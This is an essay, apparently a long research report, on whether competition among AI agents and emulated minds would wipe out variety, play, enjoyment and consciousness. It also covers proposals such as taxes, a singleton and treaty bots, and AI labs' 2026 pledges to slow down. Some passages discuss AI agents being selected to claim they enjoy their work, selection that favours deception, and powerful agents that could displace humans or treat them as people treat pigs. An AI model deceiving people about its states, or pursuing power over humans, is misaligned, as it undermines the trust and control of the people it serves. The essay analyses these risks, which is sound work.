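Competition can preserve some variety, because markets reward specialists and an agent that does what everyone else does has to share its customers. If there are too many lawyers and too few cooks, cooks earn more and their numbers grow. But an economy with 10,000 occupations might need only 10,000 kinds of mind, each copied as often as necessary. Those minds would vary far less than 8 billion people do.

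Changing conditions can also favour variety. Suppose one trading agent triples its money in good years and loses 80 per cent in bad ones, another does the reverse, and good and bad years alternate. Over two years, each agent multiplies its money by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so either would eventually go broke if it had to live on its own earnings. An owner who divides her money equally between them at the start of every year multiplies it by (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 each year, but only because she keeps moving money from the winner to the loser. Selection between owners preserves the variety, since an owner who backed only one agent would lose to an owner who backed both.

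Uniform populations are also fragile, because whatever harms one member can harm them all. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes earlier work showing that heavy reliance on the same AI model, known as "algorithmic monoculture", can cause many users to make errors together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has a failure, whether they use different systems or the same one. But if they use the same system, all 100 have a failure at once about once a century, while there is practically no chance of that with different systems that fail independently.

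But a hospital that cares only about its own patients faces the same 1 per cent risk whether or not other hospitals use the same system, so it will buy the best one. Competition between hospitals won't preserve variety unless a shared failure hurts each of them more than a failure of its own, for instance because patients have nowhere else to go, or unless an insurer or regulator makes them pay for the extra risk. Competition between countries might preserve it, if a country that relied on one system collapsed and others survived.

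### Whether AI already makes people more alike

Studies of AI writing provide some early evidence about distinctiveness. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that the research covered 2,200 college admissions essays and that changing the prompts and settings didn't remove the concern about lost variety. The research compared essays by people with essays by GPT-4, so it doesn't show what happens when people write with AI's help.

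Other experiments have found that people's work becomes more alike when they use language models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several of them. Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a model. These writers' stories were better individually but more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. In work by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a language model to come up with ideas felt more productive, but their ideas were more similar as a group.

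If editors choose the best stories one at a time, each writer has a reason to use AI, even if the resulting magazine is less varied than readers would prefer. Competition can reduce distinctiveness in this way when people use the same tool to compete for the same rewards, even if nobody copies or eliminates anyone else.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that style may change more than content. Sourati and colleagues, described in the same review, analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programming submissions before and after ChatGPT's release. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number, called a seed, to start a random process, and after the release they quickly converged on 42. Their submissions also became more alike in syntax,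 but Burtch found no comparable fall in the variety of their meaning. People seem to have kept their own strategies but expressed them in a more standard way.

Some measurements of similarity may also be misleading. Researchers often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two lists a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

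*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) states in its title that this score reflects text length first. If AI changes how much people write, their essays could seem to converge even though their ideas had not. Burtch's separation of syntax from meaning is more informative than a single score, but it concerns programming. A programming problem may have only a few good solutions, so novelists have far more to lose from convergence than programmers do.

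Using several different assistants might help keep people's ideas varied. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares how much ideas vary among writers with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles. A single assistant may pull everyone towards the same ideas, while two might offer a wider choice but could also be distracting. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), AI does most of the writing and a person contributes at one stage, to test whether the stage matters. This will be the more realistic test if agents take over most writing, because a person's distinctiveness will then depend on how much of her contribution survives in the finished text.

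## Whether consciousness, play and enjoyment would survive selection

A novelist whose stories sound like everyone else's can still enjoy writing them if she has the time. Bostrom thinks people have time for such activities today because they live in an unusual period, which may not last.

### Why people have time to spare

Bostrom says humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their desires evolved in one environment and no longer maximise reproduction in the present one. He points out that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and a woman would donate her eggs, but almost nobody does this. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce large families before contraception, but little desire for descendants as such.

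If technology and society stopped changing, selection would slowly close the gap, perhaps by giving people an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could do this faster. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. If one person in 10,000 belonged to such a group, every child stayed in it, and couples elsewhere had two children, the group would make up half the population after about six generations. But some children leave, and a culture can lose the habits that made it grow. Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s.

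Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that rising incomes could not last, because better-paid workers would raise more children until wages fell again. He seems to have been wrong about the last two centuries, and Bostrom's explanation is that people don't want many children and take a long time to produce them. Uploads could remove both limits on population growth, and their numbers could double in days.

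Suppose uploads start with incomes a thousand times what it costs to run them. Their economy doubles every four weeks and their population every week. After four weeks, output has doubled and there are sixteen times as many uploads, so average income has fallen to an eighth of what it was. After a little over thirteen weeks, the average upload earns just enough to keep running. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Uploads that owned property and made few copies could stay rich, but they would be a tiny minority.

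Moving into space would only delay this, because territory can't grow exponentially even at the speed of light. After t years of expansion in every direction, a civilisation fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³, and its percentage growth keeps falling:

growth rate of the volume = 3/t

At 300 years the sphere's volume is growing by 1 per cent a year, and at 3,000 years by 0.1 per cent. From year 1,000 to year 2,000 it becomes eight times larger. A population growing at a steady 1 per cent a year would become about 21,000 times larger over the same period.

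Hanson thinks incomes would eventually fall even without uploads. Econlib (2009) quotes his argument that, as long as enough people can choose how many children to have, some will pass on an inclination to double their numbers at least once a century. Economic growth must eventually fall below that rate, he says, and income per person will then fall until people can't afford more children. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with him about flesh-and-blood people, with caveats. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, lists ways humanity might escape this, and warns against calling an outcome inevitable just because one can't think of an alternative. It is much easier to question the assumption that nobody will ever limit copying than to dispute the arithmetic.

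### From low incomes to joyless work

Poverty alone would not end enjoyment. Medieval peasants were poor, but they still sang and danced at weddings because they could usually spare a day. If competition raised the daily cost of running an upload to what it could earn in 24 hours of work, an upload that danced for one hour would fall about 4 per cent short of that cost, and would soon be unable to pay for its computer.

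In the scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest agents might do nothing except repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He suggests that much of what makes life worth living consists of things people do for their own sake, such as joking, falling in love, playing games and bringing up children. People have a taste for these activities because it helped their ancestors, but it may not help anyone in the future. Even if the fittest agents were conscious, Bostrom thinks their world would have lost most of what gives life value.

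An upload could afford a life of leisure by running slowly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which discusses Hanson's book about uploads, *The Age of Em*. An upload puts $10 into a bond that pays 1 per cent a year, and the 10 cents of annual interest is enough to run it at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. It experiences about one week every twenty years. Meanwhile, faster minds live through centuries, and if they start a war, the upload may lose its data centre within a few minutes of its own time. So some enjoyment could survive at very low incomes, but only for minds that took almost no part in the world.

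In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares the loss of human qualities to one of Spiegelman's experiments with RNA. Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA everything it needed for copying, so it no longer had to make a protein coat or infect a cell. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220 because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala fears that minds will lose jokes, music and mourning in the same way once the conditions that made these useful are gone.

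The comparison is weaker than it seems because Spiegelman's RNA only had to copy itself. An agent that must design power stations or win customers can't shrink to something that only copies itself. Selection removes whatever an environment doesn't require, but the experiment doesn't show whether difficult work requires curiosity or a sense of humour.

### Nobody there to benefit

Bostrom's other scenario, in which minds outsource their faculties one by one, could end with no minds at all. People don't value companies or computer programs for their own sake, however complicated they are, and don't think of closing or deleting one as killing someone. A future society could consist entirely of such things, some far larger than a human mind and others far smaller. It might be immensely rich but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom fears a world in which none of the machines is conscious, though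 he has no objection to replacing neurons with silicon.

Alexander describes how an economy might get there. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that tests designs, and its chief executive with a business algorithm. Each change raises profits. At this point the batteries still go into cars that take children to football practice, and the profits buy somebody a yacht. Then banks run by algorithms replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated factories. Output keeps growing and the economic statistics look excellent, but no person benefits.

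Selection could produce an empty world, where nothing is conscious; a joyless one, where agents are conscious but never enjoy themselves; or a miserable one, where they suffer. The miserable world may be the worst, because a trillion lives that are each slightly worse than not existing could add up to something much worse than an empty planet. Evidence that AI agents are conscious would therefore be reassuring only if there were also reason to think their lives went well.

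Strong selection for output has already caused suffering in at least one species. For decades, breeders have selected chickens for rapid growth, and many of the birds now become too heavy to walk comfortably. Breeders didn't intend to hurt them, but lameness didn't stop the chickens from being sold. Selection could also leave conscious agents suffering if their pain didn't reduce their output, or if fear of pain made them work harder. But misery often makes people worse at their jobs, and if it also made agents less productive, selection would tend to remove it.

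### Whether play could survive as a signal

People danced and told stories long before contraception or modern wealth, so the present disequilibrium can't be the whole explanation for play. Some biologists explain apparently useless behaviour as a way of advertising qualities that others can't see directly. A peacock's tail is a burden, and only a healthy bird can carry a large one, so a peahen can judge a male's health by his tail. Such a signal is reliable when

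cost to a strong individual < benefit of the display < cost to a weak individual

Suppose a display brings any bird a benefit of 10, but imposes a burden of 6 on a strong bird and 14 on a weak one. The strong bird would gain 4 by displaying and the weak one would lose 4, so only the strong bird displays, and the display is evidence of its strength. If advanced agents also needed to prove their quality to possible allies, they might keep something like music or sport, and perhaps even consciousness.

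Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. Agents may also find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan looks at the applicant's accounts more than his watch. Similarly, an auditor might inspect an agent's mind directly and certify its abilities. If the inspection used 1 unit, the strong individual in the example would gain 9 instead of 4, and agents that relied on displays would fall behind.

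Not every display of wealth or strength is worth keeping. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth. Gang violence can also be a way of showing strength. Bostrom says future signals might resemble a toad's croak as easily as a nightingale's song.

The argument about auditors is the most damaging, but it requires agents that can read one another's minds and an auditor that everyone trusts. Where either is missing, displays could persist for a long time. Even then, nobody would have to enjoy them, because a display works if it is hard to fake. An agent could compose music to impress its business partners without feeling anything.

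### Would hard-working emulations have good lives?

Hanson accepts that most emulations would work very long hours for subsistence wages, but he doesn't think their lives would be bad. They would never be hungry, dirty or ill, and their virtual homes could be beautiful. Most would be copies of people who like working hard. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he advises readers who dislike this future to look at it first from the point of view of the people living in it, and to listen to what they would say about us. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on one of Bostrom's books, quotes Hanson as saying that if someone studies the details and still wants to disown these descendants, he can't confidently call that person wrong.

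Alexander admits it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because people value more than comfort and contentment, and he is willing to defend those values even if they are provincial. He also doubts that the emulations would stay as human as Hanson expects. Employers could switch off sexual desire, or apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain without side effects elsewhere, and increase the dose if a worker's thoughts drifted to philosophy. They might even control the part of the brain that produces pleasure, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. Such workers might feel intense pleasure all day and be unable to want anything except the next task.

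Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such workers wouldn't be very productive. People who take breaks get more done, partly because breaks keep them motivated and partly because a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a concentrating one misses. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build friendships and understand office politics, and love and sex help people form lasting relationships. These habits evolved because they were useful, so he expects employers to repair and adapt them instead of starting from scratch. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of person this economy would want to copy.

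That is a good answer to the idea that efficient minds must be empty or robotic, but it makes play depend on profit. If someone finds a cheaper substitute for a break, the break disappears. Restarting a rested copy every hour, as Shulman's operator does, is one such substitute. A reader of Hanson's post observed that if researchers altered an emulation to do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, its copies could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could collect 5 per cent of the industry's wages in licence fees. Many people would look for such improvements. Hanson offers no assurances about the long term and defends only the early period, which by Alexander's account would last a year or two of calendar time but thousands of years for the fastest emulations.

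If emulations enjoy their lives, their numbers might matter more than their poverty. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced minds that could collectively benefit so much that they would have a stronger claim to resources than humans do. A world crowded with cheap, contented minds might contain far more happiness than the present one, even if each mind had a less varied life than a person has today.

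All of this assumes that emulations feel anything. Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson never argues for this but tacitly treats emulations as just as human as his readers. Caplan says that if Hanson were neutral, about half of the book would concern biological humans, but he estimates that only about 2 per cent does. In comments on Econlib, Hanson answered that only people who shared Caplan's "strange conviction" would find the scenario horrifying. Another commenter asked why replacing brain cells with chips should be worse than replacing an arm, if the chips did the same job and produced the same experiences. But Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether chips would produce the same experiences.

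### What competition has already produced

Humans are a product of fierce competition, and they love their friends. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, Millidge uses this fact against the claim that competition destroys everything good. If strong selection produced such creatures, something must be wrong with a theory in which it leaves only ruthless copying machines.

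His explanation is that cooperative groups tend to win, so selection favours affection and friendship. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore, which teaches them things they could not have learned by repeating what already worked. Anger and even envy help keep a group together by making people punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turned these feelings into ideas they could teach children, such as duty and justice. Millidge doesn't think people owe their values to a lack of competition. When selection relaxes, he says, creatures mostly drift at random, and few of the changes are good.

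He expects the same pressures to act on AI agents only under certain conditions, and repeated dealings are one of them. Take the earlier example in which peace is worth 3 to each side, war is worth 1, and a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker. After each encounter, the two sides meet again with probability d. Suppose that one attack leads to war at every later meeting. Then

value of keeping the peace = 3/(1 − d)

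value of attacking = 4 + d/(1 − d)

Peace is better whenever d is more than a third. AI agents might meet this condition, since they could live indefinitely and remember every betrayal.

The sides must also have roughly equal power. Suppose one side is so strong that open war is worth 3.5 to it instead of 1. Attacking is then worth 4 + 3.5d/(1 − d), which is more than 3/(1 − d) for any d. The strong side does better by attacking even if the two meet every day forever. Millidge notes that an agent more powerful than any other may still be weaker than all the others combined, so coalitions could restrain it for a while.

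His other, less obvious conditions are that agents can't foresee every consequence of their actions and can't read one another's minds. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out everything a theft would lead to. An agent that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it might have no use for the rule, or for a conscience. It might cooperate all its life and still not have what a philosopher would call values. If agents could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible. They would then cooperate more than humans ever have, but they would have less need for the loyalty and sense of justice that evolved to prevent cheating.

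Humans' treatment of animals shows what can happen when power is unequal. People are devoted to their dogs, yet they raise pigs, which are about as clever, in crowded sheds and kill them at six months old. Pigs can't retaliate or join a coalition, and they have nothing to trade that people can't take. Some people campaign for them, so kindness can reach beyond the group in which it evolved. But this kindness has done little for most farm animals, because treating them well costs money.

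This precedent suggests that humans would fare badly among much stronger agents, but it is less clear that enjoyment itself would disappear. Thousands of agents with similar powers might develop friendship and play among themselves while treating humans as humans treat pigs. The weakest agents would also be in danger, and copying could produce enormous numbers of them.

### What a world of power-maximizers would be like

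Even agents that valued only growth might be less dull than they are usually pictured. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that they would need to be extremely intelligent and keep learning to build spaceships and outwit rivals. They might also be varied. Millidge notes that plankton compete fiercely in what looks like a uniform ocean, yet no single kind has displaced all the rest. When one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

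Carlsmith is more doubtful about the rest of what people value. He questions the view that beauty is simply good function, as in a running gazelle, because missiles aren't especially beautiful. Useful cooperation might resemble friendship, but it wouldn't include kindness to the weak, and there would still be wars. He suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature, which some admire and others consider a horror. He also thinks a very bad outcome from unrestrained competition is plausible enough that nobody should simply let such competition happen.

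Consciousness might be harder to lose than pleasure or beauty. Carlsmith raises the possibility that any agent with a basic ability to examine itself and to model itself and the world is conscious to some degree. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness from power-maximizers without making them worse at competing, because they would need those abilities. He leaves the question open, and finds it harder to argue that such agents would feel pleasure.

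Selection would remove consciousness only if agents could do the same work with fewer resources without it. Suppose consciousness is a separate process that takes 2 per cent of an agent's energy and contributes nothing. Agents without it would have slightly more energy for growth and would gradually take over. If consciousness used no resources and contributed nothing, selection would not affect it, and it might survive or vanish by chance.

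In *Ems evolve*, a post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey explains why he doesn't fear a future of unconscious minds. People disagree about what exactly they care about, so he calls it X. If X could disappear in a single step and everyone could see that it was gone, he thinks most people would have good reason not to make copies without it. If nobody could ever observe X, nobody would know whether it was gone. He suspects that many people's concern is shallow, like the fear that cameras steal souls, which people tended to drop once cameras became useful.

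McCluskey worries more about people losing what they care about in tiny pieces. Suppose a woman can double everything else she values by giving up a millionth of what she cares about. After twenty such trades, she has about a million times as much of everything else and has lost only 0.002 per cent. Refusing would be strange. But later trades may offer much less in return, and competition may force her to accept them. She lets a program choose her route today and write her letters next year, and there may never be an obvious place to stop. McCluskey takes some comfort in the possibility that engineers could design minds to enjoy work, which would make constant work much less grim. This assumes that people can recognise enjoyment in a mind very unlike their own.

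Some of these claims could be right or wrong whatever consciousness turns out to be, while others depend on a theory that nobody has:

| Claim | Does it depend on a theory of consciousness? |
|---|---|
| Free copying drives average income down to subsistence | No |
| Agents that spend time on play lose ground when there is no slack | No |
| Competition among equals leads to cooperative behaviour | No, but whether the agents feel any affection does |
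| Emulations could have lives worth living | Yes. It requires that a copy of a brain running on a computer has experiences |
| Competition could leave a rich world with nobody in it | Yes. It requires that intelligence can work without consciousness |
| Minds that enjoy constant work would make it acceptable | Yes. It requires that they really feel enjoyment, and also a judgement about what makes a life good |

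Asking the agents would not settle whether they are conscious or enjoy anything. Customers generally prefer a cheerful assistant to a miserable one, so a company has a reason to keep the versions that say they love their work. After enough rounds of selection, nearly every agent might say so, whether it was happy, suffering or not conscious.

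## Changing humans, limiting competition or accepting replacement

If selection can make every agent claim to love its work, people can't be sure what sort of beings would replace them. They could try to keep their place by improving themselves or limiting the competition. Some writers think people should do neither and should welcome the agents as successors.

### How fast people could improve

Genetic selection is already possible on a small scale. A couple using IVF can test several embryos and choose the one whose genes best predict some trait. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much this could raise intelligence. In a simplified version of their calculation, choosing the best of ten embryos raises expected IQ by

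gain = 1.54 × 7.5 × √v

Here 7.5 is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the genetic differences between siblings. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The share of the differences that the test detects is v. Selecting with a perfect test would add about 11.5 points. Selecting with a test that detected a tenth of the differences, closer to what is possible today, would add fewer than 4.

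A child born from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would not start work until the late 2040s. AI companies move much faster. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the AI company Anthropic, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, less than seven weeks later.

Brain implants work in adults, so they avoid the wait, but so far they have mainly restored lost abilities. In 2023 two research groups in California reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, which is at most about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so a healthy person would gain nothing from them. A better implant might let her consult an AI without typing, but it wouldn't speed up her own thinking. By Amdahl's law, if she still does a tenth of the work in her own head, she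 and the AI can be at most ten times as fast as she was alone, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival that leaves her out.

Emulation would replace the biological brain altogether. In the likely procedure, as Bostrom describes it, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and use software to reconstruct a detailed map of the neurons and their connections. A computer would then use the map and models of how neurons behave to simulate the brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves. If AI systems do most of the remaining research needed to emulate a human brain, very capable AI will already exist when the first human emulations arrive.

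Brain emulations would also be expensive to run. In the estimates Sotala collected, a detailed copy of a brain could need up to 10¹⁴ times as much computing as an efficiently designed AI. Even if it needed only a thousand times as much, few employers would hire an unmodified emulation.

### Small improvements and large ones

Most parents would welcome a few extra IQ points for their children, but that would not bring a lawyer's fee down to the cost of running an AI agent. Closing that gap would require much larger changes to people, and competition would determine which ones.

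Suppose an accountant becomes an emulation so that she can keep her job and go on seeing her friends. In the first year she gives up sleep. Later she removes the boredom that makes her look up from her work. Her friends also distract her, so she stops wanting to see them. Each change keeps her employed, but together they end the friendships she became an emulation to keep.

Bostrom suggests a precaution he calls a safety pact. Before changing herself, the accountant could authorise agents she trusts, perhaps including an unaltered copy of herself, to reverse any change she would not have approved of beforehand. This would protect her from changes she didn't foresee, but not from competition, because every reversal would leave her slower than rivals who had made no such pact.

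The dilemma matters less if people don't have to outwork the agents. Modest improvements to people could keep them healthy or help them understand what their agents are doing. A voter who can follow a complicated argument is harder to mislead, even if she could never have produced it herself. But people improved this way still need an income, so they depend on their property or on rules that limit competition.

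### Preventing dangerous types or changing what succeeds

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from rivals that devote everything to growth. People could prevent such rivals from arising or change which traits succeed.

Copying errors are the easiest source of new types of mind to prevent, because engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy it. But new types also appear when minds learn, grow up or combine with parts of other minds, and nobody can predict all the results. Preventing every dangerous type might require society to ban experiment and never reorganise, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and he sees no ethical way to remove them. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting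 role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

The other approach allows agents that care only about growth to exist. Many of them would be harmless or useful, and eudaemonic agents could gain despite holding a smaller share of resources if the total grew enough. Bostrom worries only about those that would reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents. Banning outsourcing would stop the mindless outsourcers but also prevent a lot of useful work, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their faculties.

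How heavy the tax would have to be depends on how much the eudaemonic side wants to keep. Take the earlier growth rates, 10 per cent a year for agents' wealth and 3 per cent for people's. If people own a fraction s of a country's wealth, a yearly tax on the agents' wealth, paid to the people, keeps that fraction constant when

tax rate = (10% − 3%) × s

| People's share of the country's wealth | Yearly tax on agents' wealth | Growth of the whole country | Years for a rival growing at 10% to double its relative size |
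|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 9.3% | 99 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 20 |
| 90% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 11 |

A small share is cheap to protect, while keeping nearly everything would cost the country most of its growth.

Bostrom expects that without a tax, people who value conscious, playful beings would pay too little to preserve them. A million people might all want such beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference, so she spends the money on something else. A tax avoids this problem by making everyone contribute.

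He also objects to calling such a policy help for the weak and unfit, because laws and institutions already help determine who is fit.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A country that taxes its fastest-growing agents will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Its government may have stopped selection among its own residents, but selection continues through competition between countries. Bostrom adds that if a government expected the subsidies to ruin it, it might cut them in advance, and people would lose the protection before any rival had overtaken the country.

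Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it has no outside competitor. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of powers, or even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced. He thinks a singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules.

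The argument holds only if the rivalry between powers is fierce and lasts a long time. In the table, a country that protects a tenth of its wealth takes a century to fall behind by a factor of two, which leaves plenty of time for the rival to change its own policies. Real countries also keep many rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many governments restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But he doubts such freedom will last. Technology has recently changed so quickly that selection hasn't had time to remove institutions poorly suited to it. If progress slowed, selection could remove them.

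### Routes to coordination, and what could block them

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination between separate powers or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent it. If it is unavoidable without at least one of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

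Each probability on the right assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and the formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first. Someone who put the three probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but he argues that nobody can dismiss the danger without being very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

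A world government might grow out of existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build a bomb, but it can't use force against them. A new religion or ideology might succeed where such agencies fail. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires without foreseeing the rise of Islam.

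Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. If China or the United States, which each have about 15 per cent now, went through a similar acceleration, it could end up with nearly all of it. But several countries might accelerate at about the same time, and a poor country can sometimes deter a much richer one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it influence far out of proportion to its economy. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would also have to last. Even a million years would be a small part of the time the Earth can still support life.

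Separate powers can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

AI would be harder to police than fishing boats, because a government can train a model in secret. Countries also might not keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land accordingly. The first country could use its new land to grow stronger and then demand the rest. Assadi discusses deposits that a cheating country would forfeit, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement.

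Rivals would then have to trust the machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that would look honest to experts but secretly cheat. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. Some writers hope that advanced AI systems will solve this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another from their code than we learn about a person from a brain scan.

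### What control could cost

Bostrom himself warns that trying to create a singleton could produce a permanent, oppressive world government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a tyranny might be unusually stable because its subjects and rulers would have no free country to compare it with. It could also let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and refusing all change might even help it survive.

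A well-meaning world government could also do great damage by mistake. If it protected the wrong things, or misunderstood what made lives good, no rival society would exist to show that another way worked better. It would have to judge which new kinds of agent might become dangerous and stop them while they were still weak and had harmed no one. Officials with that power could easily use it against critics, or to protect established companies from better competitors. People who argue for a world government usually picture a good one, but the government they get may be worse.

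Controlling only the copying of AI systems would be less drastic. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it no longer favours deception. The first and third proposals closely match Bostrom's two options. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, the authors want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

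An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, proposed something similar for robots that evolve. They would reproduce only at a few centres, where staff could count and test them, limit daily production and shut the process down. That could work because each new robot body has to come out of a workshop. But a copy of an AI model needs only a suitable computer, and many people already have copies of open models. Absolute control would therefore mean watching an enormous number of private computers, and whoever watched them would control most of the world's labour and perhaps its soldiers.

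Müller and colleagues told Boudry that governments should act before the danger is certain, but the principle they quoted is about "cost-effective measures", and the risk of tyranny counts when judging whether a measure is cost-effective. Rules for the few companies that train the largest models would therefore be much easier to justify than control over every copy.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

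The companies that train the largest models have already tried to restrain their competition. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

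Putting this into practice was harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of an Axios article from early December, says that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

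Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Shortly before the September statements, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. By late November, according to the same Axios article, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who make such demands will have less influence if AI takes over more of the research.

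On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI may become.

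Anthropic also promised that after training a model that advanced the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and would let regulators block training or release. His reason, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

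Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI, once it begins to improve itself, might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would add one to one and a half years. Either delay would end long before a child selected as an embryo could learn to read.

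Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company released new products throughout the autumn. But its author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which is the same pressure Bostrom describes for countries.

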